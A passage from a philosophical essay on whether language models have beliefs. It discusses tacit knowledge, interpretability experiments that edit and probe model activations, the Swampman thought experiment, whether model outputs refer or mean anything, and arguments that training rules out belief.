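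Davies's condition answers a question W. V. Quine had raised about unspoken rules. If several rules fit what someone does, and the person can't state any of them, what makes one of them the rule that guides the behaviour? Davies could say that a rule guides the behaviour if all the cases it groups together share a cause.

Anna can still have beliefs. She understands all hundred sentences, and she may believe that John is bald as firmly as Ben does. She lacks a shared cause for the sentences about John, but a single state might still cause everything she does with one particular belief, such as saying that John is bald, buying him a hat and concluding that he doesn't need a comb. When the question is whether a system believes one proposition, the performances that matter are its various uses of that proposition. Block's machine has no such state, because a programmer chose each of its replies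 about Paris separately, for a particular point in a particular conversation.

Evans did not think that Ben's state for *a* was a belief. He compared a person who believes that a substance is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it after being ill. The person may avoid the substance, keep it away from their family, give it to an enemy, or take tiny doses to build up resistance. The belief can serve many different projects, depending on what else the person wants and believes. The rat only avoids the substance, so saying that it believes the substance is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it was once made ill by the substance and now avoids it. Ben's state for *a* is like the rat's because it only helps him interpret sentences containing *a*.

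Philosophers call states like Ben's "tacit knowledge". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of Ruth, an English speaker who can state that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois but cannot state the theory of meaning that her understanding of English relies on. So even if a language model's answers about Paris share a cause, someone still has to show that this cause is more like Ruth's knowledge of Chicago than her knowledge of that theory.

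### Do language models have shared causes?

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge. Davies had set three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must represent something.
- Causal systematicity: wherever the inputs and outputs follow a pattern in meaning, a shared cause must produce the outputs that fit the pattern.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that fit the pattern must share some feature that brings the shared cause into play. Here "syntactic" refers to the physical form of the input inside the system, and has nothing to do with grammar.

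The first condition is easy for a language model to meet, since its inputs and outputs are words. Davies thought neural networks would usually fail the third. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no feature in common, nothing ensures that the network will process them the same way.

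Budding replies that this condition is too strict. A language model first turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. She thinks it is enough for similar inputs to start with similar embeddings, because the model then tends to process them in the same way.

Closeness alone seems too weak to do this. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so their embeddings are probably fairly close too, but the network has to give different answers about them. Budding may have a better reply. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, a word's first embedding contains no information about the words around it. A model therefore starts with the same numbers for "coffee" in both phrases, which looks very much like the shared feature Davies wanted. This doesn't help when a question describes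 the Eiffel Tower without naming it, as in "the iron landmark built for the 1889 World's Fair".

Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, using GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the network's activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought the answer back. They then edited the weights in one of those parts so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model usually gave the new location when they reworded the question, and its answers about unrelated subjects mostly stayed the same. Budding argues that if each wording had a separate process, an edit made with one wording would not have changed the answers to the others.

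She gives several reasons for caution. Some edits failed to carry over to new wordings or changed unrelated answers. The same units in a network often take part in many processes, so a shared cause may have no clear boundary. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing those Meng's method had picked out. The information may therefore be spread over several layers, and the method may find only some of them.

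This last result also suggests a more basic problem, which is that an edit could create a shared cause where there was none before. Suppose ten clerks have always set their own prices, and a new manager orders them all to charge five pounds. Their obedience doesn't show that anyone coordinated their prices before. Similarly, an edit might be strong enough to override several separate processes that all used to lead to "Paris". Evans's test of loss is better in this respect, because it removes something instead of adding a new influence. If disabling one part of the network made the model fail on every wording about the Eiffel Tower, and on little else, this would be stronger evidence that the wordings had shared a cause all along.

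Budding does not claim that tacit knowledge is belief. Still, the state in GPT-J seems to do more than Ben's state for *a*. She reports that after an edit to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it generated text in which people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. This looks like an inference from the new location, and inference is one of the many uses Evans expected a belief to have.

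### Four criteria for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether a state inside a language model is like a belief. The criteria apply to states that mark sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that researchers try to read with a probe.

- Accuracy: on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, the state should usually mark true sentences as true and false ones as false.
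- Coherence: its verdicts should fit together. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and it should be able to handle combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, in the way a believer relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

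A state can meet each criterion more or less fully, and the more fully it meets them overall, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a probe can do well on one set of sentences without detecting truth in general. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had done well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

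Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should be confident that it is either even or odd. But a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent.

Uniformity is the hardest condition to defend, and it is better seen as a requirement for measuring beliefs than for having them. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative statements. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence that current models lack uniformity. But they say they require it partly for practical reasons, since a researcher can't easily read a state that takes a different form for every subject. A system that stored facts about cities in one form and facts about numbers in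 another would be inconvenient to study, but it could still believe both.

### Why use requires an intervention

A state could be accurate, coherent and uniform without affecting anything the model does. This possibility matters for Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It usually chooses legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could read from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. This is excellent evidence that the network carries information about the board, but it doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose moves, so Goldstein and Levinstein treat causing behaviour as a separate condition.

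To find out whether the model uses a state, researchers have to change the state, keep the prompt the same and see whether the model answers differently. A correlation between the state and the answers isn't enough, because both could be effects of something earlier in the network. Similarly, a barometer falls before a storm, but holding its needle in place won't prevent the storm.

Researchers also need to know what difference to expect. This is easy for grammar. If they change the state that marks "people" as plural, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". It is harder for belief, because what people do with a belief depends on what they want. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain to stay dry. If researchers alter the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and the model then recommends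 the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state. But a model trying to get the person wet would recommend the umbrella only after losing the true belief. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that nobody understands how a language model works overall well enough to test for use in every kind of task.

So someone who holds the ground claim can't ignore behaviour. They also still face the difficulty illustrated by Stalnaker's skater and stuntman, which examining the network's internals does not remove.

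### Strengthening the answer a model did not choose

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment of this kind on two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. In one task they made a false claim and then asked about it, as in "George Auriol worked in London. Where did George Auriol work?" The correct answer was Paris, and they used only questions that the models answered correctly without the false claim. In a second task the models had to work out what a pronoun referred to. For example, in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen", "it" refers to the flower.

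The models reasoned in writing before giving a final answer. Meanwhile, the researchers measured how strongly each possible answer was present inside the network:

1. They copied a piece of the model's internal activity at one point in its reasoning.
2. They inserted the copy into a second run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x".
3. They checked whether the text that followed mentioned Paris or London.
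4. They repeated this for many points and layers, and calculated the proportion of copies that yielded each answer.

They treated each answer's presence in the network as a belief and called this proportion its "belief dominance". They then subtracted the false answer's belief dominance from the true answer's. With no false claim in the prompt, the median difference was 0.45 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama. When the prompt asserted the false answer, the difference fell to −0.35 and 0.21. When the prompt mentioned the false answer in a neutral sentence, such as "Ankara is a city", it fell only to 0.34 and 0.49. The measure therefore responds to more than the appearance of a word in the prompt.

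To test whether these states affect what the model says, the researchers took a piece of activity that contained the answer the model had not chosen. They added it repeatedly to the network's activity as the model reasoned, and stopped before the final answer. They then calculated

m = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

where the scores are the numbers that the network converts into probabilities. In the pronoun task, the plausible reading took the place of the true answer. They counted the intervention as a success if m moved in the intended direction. By chance, this would happen about half the time.

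| Task and model | Success when strengthening the true or plausible answer | Success when strengthening the false or implausible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, Gemma | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Facts, Llama | 83.3% | 75.5% |
| Pronouns, Gemma | 73.5% | 67.3% |
| Pronouns, Llama | 71.4% | 82.6% |

These figures are good evidence that the inserted activity influences the outcome, but they don't show how often the model changed its answer. If m fell from 6 to 5.5, the intervention would count as a success even though "Paris" would still be the more likely answer.

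It is also unclear whether the inserted activity is a belief. The researchers strengthened a representation of Paris, the city, whereas the belief would be that George Auriol worked there. Someone who denies that he worked in Paris also has Paris in mind. The researchers averaged over all of the model's reasoning to reduce the effect of passing mentions, but a word can stay on someone's mind for a long time without their believing anything new. For example, a jingle can make you more likely to name a brand of soap without persuading you that it cleans better.

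A useful test would apply the same intervention to a question that needs the fact but has a different answer. For example, a model could be asked which country's archives a biographer of Auriol should search for his employment records. If strengthening "Paris" made the model more likely to say "France", the state would be doing more than making the word "Paris" more likely. A sceptic could still reply that the model just associates Paris with France.

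Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tried a different task, in which they showed each model thirty questions labelled from 1 to 3. The labels indicated how dominant a particular answer had been when the model processed each question, but the researchers didn't explain this. The models then had to label new questions. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48 per cent of the time and Llama 46 to 54 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The researchers then inserted activity containing the false answer without changing the text. Gemma gave the false answer the highest label 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent. The intervention had no effect on Llama in the pronoun task, where the signal was already weak.

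The inserted activity affected both Gemma's answers and how Gemma labelled its own state, so the activity comes a little closer to having the many uses that Evans required of a belief. But a representation that was merely prominent could have both effects. The experiment is stronger evidence that models have inner states that help cause their answers than that those states are beliefs.

### Should belief depend on what is hidden?

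Schwitzgebel would object that none of this should decide what a system believes, because on his account only its dispositions matter. Anna and Ben would then have the same beliefs about what the hundred sentences mean as long as they would use the sentences alike, whatever is going on in their heads. Theories that require a stored state seem to have the strange result that someone who knew exactly how Geraldine would act, think and feel about her son would still have to ask which sentence was stored in her mind.

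He also argues that the view of beliefs as stored sentences fits ordinary belief badly. Most people believe that there are eight planets. If a belief is a stored sentence, there must be a yes-or-no answer to whether they also believe that there are fewer than nine, or fewer than 127. But it seems absurd to suppose that people have stored an endless list of such sentences.

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend the theory he is attacking. They hold that a belief is a stored mental representation structured like a sentence. It counts as a belief, rather than a desire or a supposition, because it obeys certain laws about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Psychologists have to discover these laws, which may not match what people ordinarily say about belief.

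They think Schwitzgebel's questions have answers. People have probably stored that there are eight planets and can infer that there are fewer than 127. Inferring usually takes longer than retrieving, so reaction times can help to tell the two apart if researchers allow for other causes of delay. Geraldine may have stored both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't. Different stores can guide different behaviour, with one controlling what she tells her friends and the other making her suspicious when he comes home late. David Lewis once noticed such a conflict in himself. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

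Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue mainly that dispositions leave too much unexplained. In one experiment, people who had to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the structure of the sorters' beliefs about their task, since the second group had to work with a representation containing two negations. Schwitzgebel could include slow sorting among the dispositions of someone with the second belief, but this would not explain why that belief makes people slow.

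Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also discuss a 1959 study in which people did a very dull task and then received either one dollar or twenty for telling others it was fun. Those paid one dollar later said they had liked the task more. The usual explanation is that twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie, while those paid one dollar had no such excuse and changed their minds about the task to avoid thinking badly of themselves. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that only a state with causes and effects of its own could change in this way.

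Schwitzgebel can accept these explanations of human behaviour and still deny that they show what belief is. Similarly, the bonds between atoms explain why a glass breaks, but another material might be fragile for a different reason. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that people should take belief to be whatever the best explanations of it refer to, so if those explanations refer to stored representations, beliefs are stored representations.

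This is a reasonable way to find out what human beliefs are, but it is less convincing as a test for machines or for Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer. He might store information about field goals and use it in many ways without feeling any discomfort when he has to lie about it. It seems wrong to deny him beliefs because he lacks this human weakness. A more modest version of the ground claim would still require one state, or a connected group of states, to help produce many different uses of the same information. The laws of human psychology would then describe one way of meeting that requirement.

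Even this version conflicts with Schwitzgebel's view of Block's machine, and of any real model whose answers about Paris turned out to come from thousands of unconnected causes, however consistent those answers were with one another. But it doesn't require a belief to have a particular history. Neither does Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's own theory as it stands, although their laws describe, among other things, how beliefs are acquired. A law about how people generally acquire beliefs can be true even if one person acquired a belief in some other way.

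## Swampman and models without the right past

In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements and, purely by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, acquired none of the apparent beliefs he starts with by seeing, hearing or learning anything. Yet he moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

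Swampman's brain is just like Davidson's, so if asked for the capital of France, he would say "Paris" through the same processes as Davidson. The behaviour claim and the ground claim both imply that he believes what Davidson believed. But Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts at all. He told the story in "Knowing One's Own Mind", a 1986 lecture published in 1987 and included in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001).

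### A man who has never met his friends

Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes Davidson's argument that the replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". A person can recognise a friend only if they have met before, and Swampman has never met anybody. Some philosophers similarly think that remembering requires a memory trace of the original experience.

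Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friend, because they have never met, but this doesn't settle whether Swampman has beliefs. Recognition may require a certain past, as being divorced does. A replica of a divorced man is not divorced, because the replica never married. But Swampman could still believe, wrongly, that he had met the friend before. To rule this out, Davidson needs the further claim that a creature can't have thoughts about anything without the right past.

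Davidson thought that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends on what has caused the person to use them. In later essays he described triangulation, in which two people respond to the same object and to each other's responses, as when a child and a parent both look at a dog and notice each other doing so. He thought that language gets its content through exchanges like this. Swampman has never taken part in one, although he makes the sound "dog" in all the right situations.

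### What brain states are for

Ruth Millikan had described a similar replica in 1984, formed when randomly moving molecules happen to come together. She also denied that it would have beliefs, hopes or fears, but mainly because it had no evolutionary history. Davidson was more concerned with its lack of past experience.

Millikan's reason comes from a teleological theory of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes such theories, which tie what a state represents to its function, as in the example of the frog and the flies. On Millikan's view, function depends on history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so the heart's function is to pump.

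David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies this idea to monkeys with three alarm calls. They run into the trees when they hear the first, look up when they hear the second, and look down when they hear the third. What each call represents depends on how the listeners respond, because a call is true in the circumstances in which that response would help them survive. Running into the trees helps against leopards, so the first call represents a leopard. If a monkey gives this call because of a shadow, the call is false.

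Fred Dretske also tied content to function, but he allowed functions to come from learning within a single life. When Evans's rat learned to avoid the substance that had made it ill, a state in its brain acquired the function of keeping the rat away from that substance. Swampman has not yet learned anything, so nothing in his brain has acquired a function. Dretske compared him to a car that a whirlwind assembles by chance and that matches Dretske's own Toyota molecule for molecule. A needle stuck at "full" on its dashboard would not be giving a false reading, because nobody put it there to show how much fuel was in the tank.

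### Is the dispute only about words?

Millikan takes seriously the possibility that the dispute is only about how to use the word "thinking". She recalls William James's story about campers who walked round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk kept moving to the opposite side, always with its stomach towards them. They went round the squirrel in the sense of being north, west, south and east of it, but were never behind it. People can argue about whether this counts as going round only because someone who passes on all four sides of an animal usually passes behind it too.

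A man who thinks about his wife normally has a human evolutionary history, past dealings with her, a brain arranged in a certain way and a readiness to respond to her. Swampman has the brain arrangement and perhaps the readiness, but he has no evolutionary history or past dealings with her. The ordinary use of "thinks about" may not settle whether that is enough for him to think about her.

Millikan thinks the question is about more than how we use words. Psychologists can learn about people in general by studying a few because humans inherit copies of the same genes, and natural selection keeps removing harmful variations. Swampman resembles humans only by accident, so she concludes that human psychology doesn't apply to him. She also argues that his organs have no functions. If cannibals could make good soup from his brain, being a soup ingredient would be as much its function as thinking.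 In her view, activity that has no purpose is not thinking.

This explains why nobody could have predicted that Swampman would be like us, but it is less convincing about what he is like once he exists. If psychologists asked him to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, he would be slow for whatever reason Davidson would have been. Although his brain got its structure by accident, that structure still explains his behaviour. Similarly, glass formed when lightning strikes sand can be as brittle as glass from a factory. Millikan needs to show that belief is more like belonging to a species, which depends on ancestry, than like brittleness.

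### Beliefs at once, beliefs later

Many people find it obvious that Swampman has beliefs from the start. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses this intuition by adapting Shylock's speech in *The Merchant of Venice*: doesn't Swampman have eyes, hands, senses and passions, and wouldn't he laugh if someone tickled him? There is also an argument for this view. When Swampman leaves the swamp, he walks to Davidson's house, not the one next door. The obvious explanation is that he believes he lives there. Anyone who rejects this explanation has to say that some other state sends him to that house, combines with his apparent desires and leads him to apparent conclusions. It is hard to see how this state differs from a belief, except in its name and its lack of a past.

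A defender of the history claim could reply that Swampman has no beliefs at first but soon acquires some. After a week in the house, he has seen it and learned his way around any furniture that has moved since the lightning. If he talks to the neighbours, he takes part in triangulation. This reply makes the history claim less shocking, but it works better for Davidson's and Dretske's views than for Millikan's, because Swampman would still have no ancestors.

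But he would then acquire his beliefs in a strange order. He would soon have thoughts about the house but none about Davidson's old schoolteachers, although he would talk about both with equal confidence. A state could also become a belief without anything in his brain changing at that moment. This is not absurd in itself, since a man can become an uncle while he is asleep. But people explain how a man walks home by saying what he believes, and never by saying that he is an uncle.

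Some defenders of teleological theories, including Papineau and Millikan, reply that imaginary cases should not decide the matter. The discovery that water is H₂O showed that a clear, drinkable liquid that filled lakes and fell as rain could still fail to be water, though someone might earlier have felt sure that any such liquid would be water. If a theory of content is similarly an account of what representation is in actual creatures, intuitions about a creature that has never existed carry little weight against it.

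This is a fair reply to someone who has only an intuition, but it doesn't help with real cases that raise the same problem. Every trait that natural selection has favoured first appeared in some animal. Suppose a mutation gives one fish a cell that detects the scent of a predator and makes the fish flee. No ancestor had such a cell, so on a strictly evolutionary account it represents nothing in this fish. Yet it may represent a predator in the fish's distant descendants, where it does exactly the same thing. A theory that allows functions to come from learning may do no better, because the fish was born with the response.

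### What a belief is about, and whether it is a belief

History could determine what a belief is about without determining whether something is a belief at all. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have been alike in every respect relevant to their thinking. But when each said "Water is wet", the person on Earth was talking about H₂O and the double about XYZ, because those were the liquids that people on each planet had been using the word for.

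Both people in Putnam's story have beliefs. To conclude that Swampman has none, someone has to argue further:

1. A belief must have content: it must represent the world as being some way.
2. Only history can give a state content.
3. Swampman's states have no relevant history.
4. So his states have no content, and he has no beliefs.

Twin Earth shows that a difference between two people's pasts can affect what they are thinking about. It doesn't establish the second premise, because it leaves open whether present dispositions could supply some content when there is no past at all. Millikan argues that they could not, because only history can determine which thing a thought refers to. For example, if Davidson's wife had an identical twin, Swampman might greet either woman in the same way, so his dispositions would not settle which of them he had in mind.

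Her argument is strongest for thoughts about particular people and places, and weaker for the thought that two and two make four, or that it is raining when rain is falling on Swampman's head. "Paris is the capital of France" contains two names, so the example favours the history claim. But even someone who agrees that Swampman is not thinking of Paris could credit him with a belief that has narrow content, which is whatever his state has in common with Davidson's regardless of the outside world.

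### Two identical sets of weights

Developers usually train a language model once and then copy its weights to many computers. The copies inherit the history of that training because they exist as a result of it, even though the computers they run on took no part in it. The version of Model B that a hardware fault produced does not inherit Model A's history, because no chain of causes connects their weights. If each model had a trillion 16-bit weights, a fault that set Model B's at random would have a one in 2^16,000,000,000,000 chance of matching Model A's, where the second number has almost five trillion digits.

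Block thought that an accidental origin made no difference to whether his machine was intelligent, but many philosophers think it affects what words refer to. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply to AI a theory from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, on which relations to the outside world determine what a name refers to. On this theory, nobody could find out what "Paris" refers to by examining the computations inside a system. Model A's word could refer to Paris because its training text came from people whose use of the name goes back to the city. The chance copy has no such connection. But Cappelen and Dever also think that words can get their meaning in several ways, so lacking this connection doesn't necessarily stop the copy's word from referring to Paris.

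Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two occurrences of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants at a picnic happen to trace its shape in the sand. In the other, a student called Luke sends it in a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof. Even so, Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. This is because Luke, though he knows almost nothing about Peano, picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

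A language model also picks up names from such people. Critics say that a model sees only strings of symbols, and that the arrangement of symbols can't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings in the training text have histories of use, and that these histories can determine what the strings refer to even if the model has no access to them, just as Luke didn't know the history of "Peano".

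Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the necessary intention may be very slight, as it is in young children, and they leave open whether models can have it. They describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but Izzy is human, so it doesn't show that a model has the necessary intention.

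### Photocopies, random words and Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe how words can have meaning even when whatever produces them has no intentions. If a page of a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and is accidentally copied, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative meaning. Words have basic meaning when they come directly from something with beliefs, desires and intentions, such as the biographer.

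But unlike photocopiers, language models also write new sentences. To explain how these can have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a large body of text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words don't form a meaningful sentence, because their order doesn't depend on how people put sentences together. Another program takes a human sentence and replaces each name with a random one. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but still meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original.

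A sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense, like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald propose that a program's new sentences are meaningful if the program is causally sensitive to whether its source text is intelligible. Language models seem to pass their rough test, which is whether the program would reliably produce intelligible text from an intelligible source and gibberish from gibberish.

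This account treats both the prompt and the training data as source text, which has an odd consequence for the chance copy. If a user asks the copy for the capital of France, it can take the word "France" from the question, but it has no source for "Paris". If the user asks whether Paris is the capital of France, it has a source for both names. So its answers could contain names with derivative reference even though nobody trained it. It is less clear whether the whole answer would be meaningful, because no human text shaped how the copy puts words together.

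Derivative meaning doesn't require belief. If all of Model A's words had only derivative meaning, its training would explain how "Paris" in its answers refers to Paris, but the model would no more believe its answers than a photocopier believes the pages it copies. So a causal history can determine what a system's words are about without giving the system any beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald doubt that derivative meaning explains every case. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed when the Reign of Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited this reference from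 the training text.

Perhaps the reference comes from human intentions at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training. But models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text.
- The developers. But if two teams built the same model for different purposes, it would be odd if only one of the two produced meaningful text.
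- The person who wrote the prompt. But a random process might have produced the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader. But a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has shaped in sand, and those words have no meaning.

They think the appeal to readers is the most promising of these. But a simpler explanation is that GPT-4 intended the name to stand for Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Anyone with some confidence in interpretivism should therefore become more confident that models have beliefs and intentions.

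This argument relies on what the model does and would do, so it applies equally to the chance copy, which would also write about Marion Starlight. It is less clear who the copy would be writing about, since it has no earlier connection with Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald also suggest asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts. They expected models to succeed but reported no test. The chance copy would have less trouble referring to those parts, because they would be in the conversation.

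### The argument that models' outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models have none of the right kind. They support the first claim with examples of ambiguity. In one, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and thinks that is what she means. Yet what she said seems false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even unambiguous words need intentions to have meaning, since any string of sounds could belong to many possible languages.

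They support the second premise by describing how models work. A model receives tokens, which often don't match whole words or meaningful parts of words. It represents "bat" with the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. The same kind of network can also learn to process brain scans or proteins, so the model has no information that its numbers stand for language. They conclude that any beliefs a model may have are about which tokens tend to follow which.

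But the numbers for "bat", like those for "coffee", are the same only at the start, and may later differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. This leaves open whether the model means the animal, but the argument can't depend on the claim that a model never distinguishes the animal from the cricket bat.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to the comparison with photocopiers. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on the community's texts would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

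This doesn't follow, because people who speak English* can understand texts written in it, even though those texts differ in meaning from identical texts in English. A photocopier would also produce the same marks from a page of English and an identical page of English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies normally keep the meaning of the original. The example better supports the claim that weights alone don't determine what a model's words mean. As in Twin Earth, two identical models could produce the same sentence with different meanings because they learned from different communities.

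They have a stronger objection to Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that a name refers to whatever is the main causal source of the information a system received about it. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali were the main source of a model's information about the name, a bank's chatbot would refer to the boxer whenever it told a customer called Muhammad his credit score. What a name refers to must therefore depend on the conversation in which the model uses it, as well as on the model's training.

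Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that model outputs have no meaning, and that people still learn so much from them because readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. But their argument can't show that models have no beliefs, because one of its premises is that models lack the relevant beliefs and intentions. Anyone who doubts that premise needs a separate reason to accept it, and people most often point to how models are trained.

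### "It was only trained to predict text"

Swampman is said to have no beliefs because he has no past. Critics of language models more often argue that models have the wrong past, since developers trained them only to predict the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues call arguments of this sort etiological, from the Greek for "cause". The term also covers arguments about the mechanism that produces a particular answer. Some etiological arguments aim to show that a mental state is superfluous, meaning that nobody needs it to explain the behaviour, and others that it is excluded, meaning that the system can't have it.

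| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model says it has experiences because its training text was full of people describing theirs. | A model can't understand language because it didn't learn by communicating with other speakers. |
| Mechanism | A model's apparent assertions are successful predictions of the next token, so there is no need to suppose that it believes them. | A model can't feel pain because it only multiplies matrices and has no body. |

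A superfluity argument has to meet two conditions, which Grzankowski and colleagues call Competition and Better Explanation. Competition requires that accepting the debunking explanation means rejecting the explanation that mentions a mental state. Better Explanation requires that the debunking explanation be the better of the two.

Arguments that AI systems lack beliefs often fail to meet the first condition. Neuroscientists can explain why someone says "Paris" by describing brain cells, but few people conclude that the speaker has no belief about Paris. Anyone who thinks matrix multiplication rules out belief has to explain why brain cells don't. Training a model to predict text also doesn't rule out its learning something else in the process. A model has to solve a small logic problem to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", and a small geography problem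 to continue "The capital of France is".

Explaining a model's answer by its training doesn't rule out explaining it by a belief too, and the chance copy helps show why. Nobody trained the copy, so training can't explain its answers. Its weights explain them, just as Model A's weights explain Model A's answers. Training explains how Model A got those weights. A belief, if there is one, would be part of how the weights produce the answer. Similarly, a teacher's lesson explains why a child says "Paris", but the child's belief is still part of the explanation.

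When explanations of a model's answer by its beliefs and by its training compete, critics usually prefer the training explanation because it is simpler. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation only if the two are otherwise equally good. Training on a large body of text would explain the answer "Lyon" as well as it explains "Paris", so one can't use it to predict either answer. But if the model believes that Paris is the capital of France, one can predict that it will book a hotel there for a lobbyist.

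This is a good reply to a vague appeal to training, but a more specific appeal can meet both conditions. Suppose researchers discovered that a model had seen one quiz question thousands of times in training, and now answers it using a mechanism that responds only to that wording. They could predict that the model would fail when the fact came up in any other way, and they would have little reason to attribute the belief to it. The narrow mechanism inside the model now counts against belief, and the model's training is evidence of that mechanism.

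Grzankowski and colleagues allow that some superfluity arguments may succeed. Models learn from many human descriptions of experience, which plausibly explains why a model would describe experiences whether or not it had any. The argument doesn't carry over to belief, which they think can be understood in less demanding terms.

To show that models lack a mental state, an exclusion argument must identify a condition that the state requires and give evidence that models don't meet it. Grzankowski and colleagues think both steps are usually hard. For example, critics say that models can't represent what a speaker intends because their training text involved no communication with a listener. But a model might learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps it predict what they write, or because developers later reward it for answers that people prefer. Whether understanding requires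 such representations is also controversial.

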